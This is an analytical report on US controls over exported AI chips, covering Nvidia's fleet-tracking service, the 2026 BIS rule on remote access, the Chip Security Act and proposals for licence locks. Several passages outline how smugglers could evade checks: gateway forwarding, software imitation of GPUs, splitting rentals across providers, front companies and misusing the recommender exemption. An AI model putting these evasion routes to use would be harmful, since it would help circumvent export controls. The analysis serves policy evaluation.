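The operator's other options are to keep diverted GPUs online or to fake their presence:

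| What the operator does | What Fleet Intelligence would show | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts GPUs without ever enrolling them | Nothing | Comparing enrolled serial numbers with deliveries |
| Enrols GPUs, then ships them | Machines that go offline and stay offline | Asking the owner to account for each one |
| Runs GPUs in China through a gateway abroad | Genuine GPUs, possibly in a permitted country | A signed and timed reply, or a site visit |
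| Imitates absent H100s in software | A normal inventory without attestation | A site visit that tests the GPUs |

The most worrying option for Blackwell chips is running them in China and connecting them to Nvidia through a gateway. Attestation would confirm that each chip was genuine and running, and daily reports would arrive on time, but the reported location could be false. The GPUs would have to stay connected to Nvidia's servers indefinitely, which the buyer in China may not accept. The buyer would also depend on the front company. But for a large cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars, both sides might think it worthwhile. Unless Nvidia adds a location check that a gateway cannot defeat, compulsory enrolment could make some diverted GPUs appear compliant.

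### Site checks and the people in charge

Nvidia also announced that it would visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips were still in their authorised locations. It had already made several such visits to Megaspeed, without opening every box. Fleet Intelligence could help by identifying the GPUs that most need inspecting.

In the example of 10,000 GPUs with 1,000 not yet online, suppose that 500 of those 1,000 have gone to China. An inspector picking GPUs at random from the whole order would need to check about 45 for a 90% chance of finding one missing. Checking only GPUs that had never enrolled would reduce that to four, because half of those are gone. This assumes that the enrolled GPUs are where the service shows them, so the inspector should also test a few of those. For Blackwell GPUs, the inspector could request an attestation on the spot and compare the result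 with the machine in front of them.

Nvidia has not disclosed how many sites it will visit, how soon after delivery, or whether it will warn customers in advance. Advance notice matters because the Super Micro indictment describes people who used it to prepare a warehouse. In the first week after delivery, most of the GPUs would still be in boxes, so a later visit would be more useful, especially if Nvidia used the enrolment data to time it.

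According to the same announcement, Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. The chief security officer and the vice president of global intelligence, whose team will work with government agencies to assess risks from products and customers, will report directly to Huang. Nvidia was still looking for an outside candidate for the compliance post when it made the announcement, according to IANS.

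Of these three people, CBS News and TechRadar mention a direct line to the board only for the compliance officer. That line matters because Jensen Huang did not tell the board about his relationship with Alice Huang. A compliance officer who found a problem with a customer close to the chief executive would need to report it to someone else, and the board's existing committee on national security and export controls is the obvious choice. The arrangement would be more credible if Nvidia gave the officer authority to stop a sale, which the press accounts do not mention.

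### AMD and Intel

Other chip companies do not appear to offer an equivalent. AMD provides programs for monitoring its data-centre GPUs, including AMD SMI and a metrics exporter much like Nvidia's, but operators run these themselves. They resemble DCGM, the local toolkit that Nvidia's agent partly relies on. AMD has no widely known service that collects data on where its customers' GPUs are, and no known requirement that neoclouds report their locations.

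Intel runs an attestation service that can cover a server's Intel processor and its Nvidia GPU together. Intel's description of it doesn't mention a location check. If the Nvidia service that checks the GPU is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. Fleet Intelligence depends on the same Nvidia service, so a fault there could make thousands of healthy GPUs miss their daily check at once. An auditor would need to know about such faults before questioning customers.

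A neocloud that objected to tracking could buy from AMD instead. Few are likely to at present, because Nvidia's GPUs are in such demand and so much AI software depends on CUDA. But Nvidia's requirement depends on its commercial strength, and the company can relax it whenever it chooses. It would have a reason to if a competitor required less tracking.

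## The 2026 rule on remote access: permitted place, forbidden user

A location check cannot show who is renting a GPU over the internet. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that when Chinese companies rent GPUs abroad, the chips stay outside China but the computing and most of the strategic benefit go there. He said they rent this way in South-East Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia.

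The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold about 2,300 GPUs, for roughly $100 million so that the Shanghai AI company INF Tech could use them. The seller was Aivres, the Californian firm that also supplied Megaspeed. Megaspeed's business with Alibaba was probably larger. Megaspeed reported $294 million of revenue for 2024. If all of that was rent at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would have paid for about 13,000 GPUs running all year.

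### Who the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the sender has "knowledge" that the site gives, or will give, a restricted company access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted.

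BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

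The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. It also applies to chips already in place. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting 400 B200s to a Chinese company next year, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Nvidia's own 49% cap on sales to Chinese customers is much looser than the BIS threshold for large providers. A provider with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the cap, but that would be almost 15 times the BIS threshold.

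The rule does not cover all remote access. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia. BIS also exempts computing that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

Data centres that were already renting significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", which effectively means losing access to new chips. Nvidia has the same leverage over neoclouds that refuse to enrol in Fleet Intelligence.

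### What sellers and cloud providers must check

The rule makes the chip seller responsible for finding out about its customer's customers. To show that it lacked knowledge of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

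A seller supplying a large data centre abroad can no longer protect itself by not asking questions. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag, and the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" unless it resolves the red flag before shipping. This is a considerable change from BIS's general guidance, which lets a seller who sees nothing suspicious rely on what the customer tells it.

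The seller's duty still centres on the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller must warn the operator at the outset that switching to restricted use needs BIS's approval, but once the chips have arrived, the operator has to notice when its customers change. The seller has to ask again only if the operator places another order or something else raises a doubt.

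Cloud providers may not be able to answer the seller's questions. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that existing contracts may not give them the information they need. A provider that rents 1,000 GPUs to a Singaporean software company knows who that company is but may have no right to a list of its users. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a permitted customer uses the GPUs to train or supply models for a restricted company.

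### The doubt about BIS's authority

Parts of the rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS has power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and it had previously advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the change.

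The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. CBS News reports that Nvidia supports legislation that would give the rule explicit authority.

BIS responds that it is regulating the chips, because a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use counts as a "transfer (in-country)" even if the chip never leaves its rack. That is a reasonable reading, since the regulations already treat a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. It is harder to say whether someone who rents computing power by the hour is an end user of the chip at all, since hotel guests use a hotel's boiler but nobody would call each new booking a transfer of the boiler.

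Some parts of the rule are more open to challenge than others. Requiring a licence to export a chip from the United States to a data centre that serves Chinese renters is close to what BIS has always done, but requiring a Malaysian operator to get a licence to keep renting out chips it already has is much more novel.

BIS can also reach the same result for new chips through export licences. The rule requires a licence for exports to Malaysia and four other countries unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent, in which case the supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can restrict cloud access as a condition of an export licence. It could therefore limit renting from each newly licensed shipment to Malaysia even if a court struck down the duty on existing operators.

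More contentiously, BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that breached the rule to disclose this voluntarily. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". These assertions may also make verification harder, because an operator that fears punishment for what it did in 2024 has a reason to be vague about who was renting its GPUs.

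### Conditions on H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relies on customer checks for chips that it lets into China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, BIS reviews licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

The text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to "employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, such as those prohibited by BIS's end-user rules, including companies on the Entity List. Sales must also comply with the controls on military uses, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the vendor ships to customers in the United States.

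A Chinese cloud company with a licence could install thousands of H200s in Shanghai and rent them to any Chinese customer that BIS does not prohibit, while a Malaysian provider that rented 758 of the same chips to one of those customers would need its own licence. This difference makes sense only if BIS reviews the Chinese company thoroughly, because the licence depends on that company turning away renters such as military universities.

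Nvidia cannot check whether a buyer in Shanghai follows the procedures described in the buyer's application. Once the buyer has the chips, the only records of who uses them are its own. According to Feith, China had not received any H200s by April 2026, so the condition had not yet been tested in practice.

### What the provider and the vendor can see

The rule makes the cloud provider the main source of information about users, and the provider knows more about them than anyone else in the chain except the users themselves.

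| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Load, power draw, memory use and errors, if the chip reports to it | Who rents the chip |
| Data-centre landlord | Total power, deliveries, visitors | Renters, and what each server does |
| Cloud provider | Account names, payments, GPUs allocated, hours used, network addresses | The purpose of the work; the user behind a reseller |
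| Reseller of computing power | Its own customers' accounts and payments | The purpose of their work |

A provider can use its records to calculate how much computing a customer has done. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit, and would have providers report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. The formula is

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

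Take 758 H100s, the smallest H100 cluster that exceeds the threshold, and suppose that a customer rents them for 90 days and gets 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

990 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 758 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Utilisation is the least certain number. Monitoring software usually reports how much of the time a GPU is busy, but a busy GPU may be running far below its peak speed while it waits for data. If the provider put 100% into the formula because its GPUs were always busy, the total would be two and a half times too high. When a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using billed hours with a default value, or estimating it from power use.

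Even an exact total doesn't show what the customer computed. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads, and running a finished model takes about two. A customer could therefore use 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, or to run the same model on about 29 trillion tokens for its users. A drug company could use the same number of operations to simulate molecules.

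The total does limit what the customer could have done. The cluster of 758 H100s would supply about 1.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, to train its V3 model in 2024. The cluster would need about five months to match that, so BIS's threshold is low enough to matter for serious model development.

The threshold in Section 744.24, though, depends on how much capacity a company rents, not for how long. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays under the threshold but does more computing than one that rents 7,000 for two months and needs a licence. Reports of total computing used would reveal the first company, but the rule does not provide for them.

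Telemetry adds some hints about end use. When a customer trains a large model, hundreds of GPUs tend to speed up and slow down together for weeks, with brief pauses while the program saves its progress. GPUs that serve a chatbot are usually busiest when its users are awake. Nvidia could look for these patterns in the readings that Fleet Intelligence collects every minute, but processing documents in bulk overnight might look like training, and neither pattern would show what the model is for.

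Small users are another difficulty because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. A group working on those could rent far less than 12 million TPP and never attract attention. Existing US controls restrict Americans who help train models when they know that the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country, but the provider has to learn the purpose from something other than the amount of computing rented.

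### Whether checks by cloud providers can work

Unlike a company that sells chips, a cloud provider deals with its customers continuously, so it can notice when payments start coming from a different company or logins from a different country. It can also cut a customer off within minutes, whereas a chip vendor cannot take back a chip it has sold.

The easiest way for a Chinese company to get round the checks is to split the work among providers. It could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected providers, staying below the threshold at each one while getting 3,000 GPUs in total, nine times the limit. If the company connected the sites through its own network and ran them as a single system, BIS might regard them as linked data centres, but each provider would see only its own share.

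Splitting would hurt a customer that wants to train one large model, since connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre. It would matter much less for running finished models or trying out many small ones. Avellar and Grunewald propose a system for providers to share information, like those that banks use against fraud. Most neoclouds would be reluctant to show rivals their customer lists, so it would be better for BIS or an auditor to receive the reports and match them.

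Nvidia could already do some of this matching. The new rule requires sellers to collect customer checks from the data centres they supply, and Nvidia supplies a large part of the market. If the same Shanghai parent company appeared in the files of ten neoclouds, Nvidia could notice, at least where it was the seller. Server builders hold the files for their own sales and would have to share them for Nvidia to check those too. Nvidia would also face legal risk from knowing about any match it found.

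Intermediaries are a harder problem. A new company in Singapore can rent GPUs in its own name and give the password to a Chinese client. The rule forbids this above the threshold, but the provider has to discover it, and it would face the same hidden owners and front companies as a chip seller vetting a buyer. The provider can at least compare the customer's size with its bill. Renting 1,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $26 million a year, a lot for a company with three employees and no product. This check would not catch a front company with a plausible AI business and real customers.

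Small providers would pay more per GPU to check their customers. For illustration, a company that rents out 350 B200s at $3 an hour, with 70% occupancy, earns about $6.4 million a year. If a compliance officer and a subscription to an ownership database cost $200,000, they would take 3% of its revenue, compared with about 0.1% for a provider with 10,000 GPUs.

The smallest providers avoid most of the burden because a company with fewer than 334 B200s cannot exceed the threshold unless its sites are linked to others. A seller should need little more from such a company than evidence of how many GPUs it has. Providers just above that size could share a screening service, which would also give them better data than they could afford alone. Some would probably find it cheaper to turn away every customer with Chinese connections, including many that the rule allows.

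### What confidential computing hides

A provider could, in principle, learn what a customer is computing by looking at the customer's programs and data. Confidential computing, the feature for which Nvidia built chip attestation, is designed to prevent that. It keeps the customer's work in a protected part of the server's memory and encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, so the provider cannot read the data, code or model even though it runs the machine.

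The provider of an encrypted cluster would still know who is paying, how many GPUs they have and for how long, and it could measure power use and network traffic. Encryption doesn't affect the compute formula or the rule's main test, which depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it has.

The exemption for recommender systems does depend on what the customer runs. BIS requires that the customer use the exempt system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and excludes anything that generates new content. A Chinese video app could rent 2,000 GPUs to recommend clips and use them at night to train a language model. Its bill would look the same, and with confidential computing the provider could not inspect the programs. Without confidential computing the provider could inspect them, but contracts often forbid this, and few providers have staff who could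 tell what a large program does.

Banning confidential computing for such customers would expose their trade secrets to the provider's staff and to anyone who broke into the provider's systems. Using attestation to confirm which program is running would be more promising. The customer would submit its recommender software to an auditor, and the server's main processor would then attest that it was running only the approved version. This might work for a program with a narrow purpose, but it would be far less useful for general training software, because the same program can train a translation model or a military one, depending on the data.

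## The Chip Security Act: making location checks compulsory

Nvidia's tracking requirement for overseas neoclouds is company policy, so Nvidia can relax it and it does not bind AMD. The Chip Security Act would legally require some check on exported AI chips, whichever company designed them. The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the Trump administration confirmed that same week that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Days later, the Republican representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster among its cosponsors.

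The sponsors offered chip companies the prospect of selling to more countries with fewer restrictions if the United States could check where the chips were. Both versions of the bill would have the Commerce Department recommend ways to allow such sales.

### How the text changed

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, but did not specify a method. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July rewrite, added a list of acceptable methods and extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Congress's budget office (CBO, 2026) described the possible methods in that version as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drafted in June for the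 House's annual defence bill, contains fuller wording.

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as China |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | On-site audits, company declarations, ping-based checks, or others that Commerce approves |
| Deadlines after enactment | 180 days | 210 days for a plan, 270 for a draft rule, one year for the final rule |
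| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | Commerce may require reports when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Who must supply data for a register of chips | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting them |

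Both texts define the covered chips by their export classification numbers, chiefly 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. The June text limits the definition to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary processors (CPUs) and network switches. It would therefore probably not cover gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, although the United States restricts their export.

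The June text suits the ping-based method better, because a check now only has to rule out China and the other destinations of concern. Pings from a landmark server in Singapore can easily rule out China, but they cannot confirm that a GPU is at the Malaysian address on its export licence.

However, that text no longer requires exporters to report that chips have reached the wrong user. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 sales to China. If such sales resumed and Tencent passed its chips to a military laboratory, the May 2025 text would require the exporter to report any credible information about it. A check designed to show that chips had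 not reached China would not detect the transfer, because the chips would already be in China legally.

### Why inspections and declarations came in

Huizenga credited the bill's final shape to technical help from the administration and "industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He did not say who asked for which change, but the wider list solves two practical problems. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Frankfurt already knows where its GPUs are, so a tracking update on each one would cost money without finding smugglers. Audits also need no new technology, so Commerce could meet its deadline even if pings proved unreliable.

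The June text allows declarations only from a company that is American or that Commerce considers reliable, and the company must keep continuous and secure control of its chips from operation through repair to disposal. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a declaration for chips in Frankfurt but require pings from chips in Johor.

If Commerce accepts a wide list of methods, the check on a risky buyer is only as strong as the weakest method it accepts from that buyer. The text calls for "periodic on-site audits or inventories" but does not require anyone to switch the machines on, so an inspector who only read labels would miss replicas like those prosecutors describe at Company-1. The test for declarations depends on where a company has its headquarters and does not consider its parent. Aivres, the Californian arm of Inspur,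 might therefore qualify unless Commerce also looked at the ultimate parent, as BIS does in its remote-access rule.

The June text protects customers' data somewhat better than the original 2025 bill, which told Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only for a second stage of requirements. The new text adds cybersecurity to that instruction, and Commerce's draft rule would have to explain how companies can share information securely and comply in countries that restrict data exports. The text also applies the confidentiality section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which generally keeps licensing information from the public. These provisions protect customers mostly from outsiders. Commerce could still keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip, and the text sets no limit on how long it could hold those records.

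Commerce would also have to study better mechanisms two years after enactment and then yearly for three more years. It would assess the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale, the mechanism's effect on chip performance and any new security weaknesses. The May 2025 text also required research into verifying what a chip computes and into altering the functions of illicitly acquired chips, but the June text omits both.

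### Progress to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had unsealed the Super Micro indictment a week earlier, which gave the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

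Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By 11 November the Senate's version included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, a related measure on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Megaspeed affair helped their effort. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed putting chip restrictions in the final bill.

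On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. They also said the bills had changed only minimally and that they expected the text within days. The defence bill now carries the Chip Security Act, but as of 4 December Congress had not yet passed it. The June wording is a good guide to the Act, though some details may differ because lawmakers circulated revised language in November.

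Congress can still drop a measure from a defence bill at a late stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority access to AI chips. This time the three bills survived the stage at which an administration usually seeks its last changes, but President Trump had not publicly endorsed them by mid-November. If he signed the package on 31 December, Commerce would have to send Congress its plan by late July 2027, issue a draft rule by late September and issue the final rule by the end of the year, leaving about three months to collect comments and revise the draft.

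### Is the technology ready?

The case for the Act is that smuggling is serious, existing chips can support a location check, smugglers will not volunteer for one, and vendors will not impose an adequate one on their own.

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for location checks was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes run on H100s.

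The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because companies that oppose deployment are asking for evidence that only deployment can provide.

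The association's three adjectives are not equally fair. Pings are new as a tool of export control, but audits are decades old. "Untested" is fair for pings across millions of GPUs, because the published trials are small and one of them located its servers with very uneven precision. "Potentially infeasible" is the hardest to defend, because the June text accepts audits and declarations and limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The phrase would fit a rule that required pings everywhere, including in northern Vietnam, where a landmark would have to be almost next to the chips.

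Foster's later account undercuts the association. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Foster is a cosponsor recalling a private conversation, so his account should be treated with some caution. However, it agrees with what Nvidia has said about feasibility, and with its decision weeks later to require tracking software at overseas neoclouds.

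Even if the account is accurate, Nvidia's representatives may have meant only that the company can identify the country of a GPU whose owner cooperates, which Nvidia already says Fleet Intelligence can do. A mandate has to work when owners don't cooperate. Nvidia may also be able to build the feature even if, as the association says, nobody knows how it will perform across a million GPUs.

The premise about volunteers is much stronger, because a front company has no reason to install optional software. Foster said he had not asked Nvidia why it was not adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia's new requirement weakens the remaining premise, but the policy names only neoclouds, has no published penalties and does not apply to other vendors.

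Opponents also argue that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

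The Huawei figure reflects Chinese buyers replacing chips that the United States restricts, so it is poor evidence that a Malaysian cloud company would give up Nvidia over a software check. The satellite precedent is more relevant, because a buyer may resent any American control that lasts after the sale. As a safeguard, the June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. CBO expects the cost to companies to stay below the official threshold for private-sector mandates, a little over $200 million a year.

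### Old chips, resales and missing replies

The June text would require a location mechanism only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a GPU that has been in Johor since 2025 would not need one until it changed hands or crossed a border. Commerce could separately verify the location of any covered chip already abroad and demand records about it. It could send an inspector to Johor, for example, but the Act would not require the GPU to respond to pings. A firmware update could add that ability to many existing chips, but only if their owners installed it. The Act would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

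The timetable could add to that stock, because the Act would give smugglers up to a year's warning. The AI Diffusion Rule's deadline had already set off a rush of purchases in South-East Asia. Commerce could shorten the warning without a new law by making location checks a condition of new export licences in the meantime.

The June text improves most on the original in how it handles resale. A reseller in Singapore that sells a server to another Singaporean company makes an in-country transfer, so the requirement would still apply after the sale. An American cloud company that sold its old GPUs would lose the continuous control its declaration depended on, and the buyer would need another method. Commerce could also demand information from anyone in the chain, including a vendor that took part only in the first sale. The May 2025 text covered only companies with an export licence or other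 authorisation, which a foreign reseller might not have.

The Act would miss chips that are sold domestically and then smuggled abroad. It does not apply to chips in the United States, so the North Carolina supplier that sold H100s and H200s to Alan Hsu would have had no duty to secure them. Hsu became an exporter when he shipped them abroad, and the law would then have required a security mechanism on them. But Hsu labelled the GPUs as "adapter modules" and probably would not have installed one. Vendors could close this gap only by putting the required software on every chip at the factory, which they might do anyway because it is simpler than making two versions.

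The two texts' reporting rules differ most in how they treat a GPU that doesn't reply to a location check. Under the May 2025 text, a licence holder had to report once it obtained "credible information" of a problem, which would have given companies another reason not to look. The June text allows a rule that requires a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place, so a GPU that stopped replying would have to be reported. This is a much better trigger, but Commerce "may" include it in the final rule and is not required to.

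If Commerce did include it, the number of false alarms would depend mostly on how many chances a chip got. Suppose that a compliant GPU has a 1% chance of failing a weekly check because of a repair or a network fault. The chance that it fails at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

With a million GPUs abroad, that would mean reports on about 410,000 compliant chips a year. If Commerce required a report only after two failures in a row, a compliant chip's chance of being reported in a year would fall to about 0.5%, or 5,000 chips. The true number would be higher, because a GPU that is under repair one week is often still under repair the next. The June text tells Commerce to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism. Allowing five or six weeks would remove most false alarms and still reveal a diverted server sooner than Commerce's check on Company-1 did.

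### A licence to run

The Act would only show where chips are, as Infobae notes. It would not provide a way to turn off a diverted GPU found in Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald likewise write that the methods they review detect violations, which investigations and penalties must then follow. Penalties work on a reseller in Singapore, which can lose its supply, but have little effect on a Chinese laboratory that already has the chip and breaks no Chinese law by using it.

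Foster wants the chip itself to enforce the rules. His first plan, in May 2025, included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill introduced that month did not require this. He now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. He has described the plan only in outline. A typical design would work like this:

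1. The vendor builds into each chip a public key belonging to the licensing authority, which may be the vendor or BIS.
2. The chip produces a fresh random number, and its owner sends that number to the authority with the chip's identity.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains both and an expiry date.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. The chip also needs a clock or a usage counter that its owner cannot reset, or the licence would never expire.

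A GPU on a network with no outside connection cannot respond to a ping, but its licence would still expire. Licensing is therefore one of the few methods that could affect a military laboratory that keeps its GPUs offline, provided the laboratory could not break the licence lock.

Licensing would still depend on detecting smuggled chips, because the authority has to decide whose licence to renew. A front company in Malaysia could forward requests from GPUs in Shenzhen and pass the signed licences back. Unless a timed reply or an inspection exposed this, the authority would keep renewing licences for the smuggled chips every month.

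Mistakes would also do far more harm, because a licence refused in error stops an honest customer's work, whereas a false alarm under the Act leads to questions. Isolated errors may be tolerable. If each GPU had a 0.01% chance of failing a monthly renewal, a cluster of 16,384 would lose one or two a month. By comparison, GPU and memory failures alone interrupted Meta's cluster of that size about 120 times a month. The serious danger is an outage at the authority or an attack on it, which could stop every customer's GPUs at once. Longer licences would reduce that risk, but a three-month licence would let a diverted chip run for up to three months.

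Smugglers would also have far more reason to attack a licence lock than a location check, because defeating the lock would give them a working GPU, while defeating the check would help them avoid suspicion. They would have the chip in hand to experiment on, so Foster's plan would probably need new hardware to resist attacks and would apply mainly to future generations. Chips already in China would keep running, since their owners would not install an update that could disable them.

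The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not ban Commerce from requiring them, because the same passage leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched.

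## China's questions about the H20: privacy, security and legal limits

Proposed compulsory location checks caused trouble for Nvidia in China long before Congress came close to passing the Chip Security Act. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Senator Cotton introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, to sell to Chinese customers within US export limits. The United States restricted its sale in April 2025 anyway, then allowed it again.

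The CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material, according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* quotes the regulator's two grounds, which were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The CAC did not name the experts or publish a test of an H20. The lawmakers' bill was not yet law, and its purpose was to find chips that were in China without permission, which H20s had.

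An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, then made the company's case in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, he seemed to be addressing US lawmakers as much as Beijing. Reber compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to optional software that reports on a GPU with its user's knowledge and consent.

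Nvidia could truthfully deny having backdoors in August 2025 and still demonstrate a location feature to customers later that year, because a chip can report its location without giving anyone access or control. Its defence based on customer consent is weaker now that it is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Those companies install the software themselves and can read its source code, so they know about it, but few are in a position to refuse.

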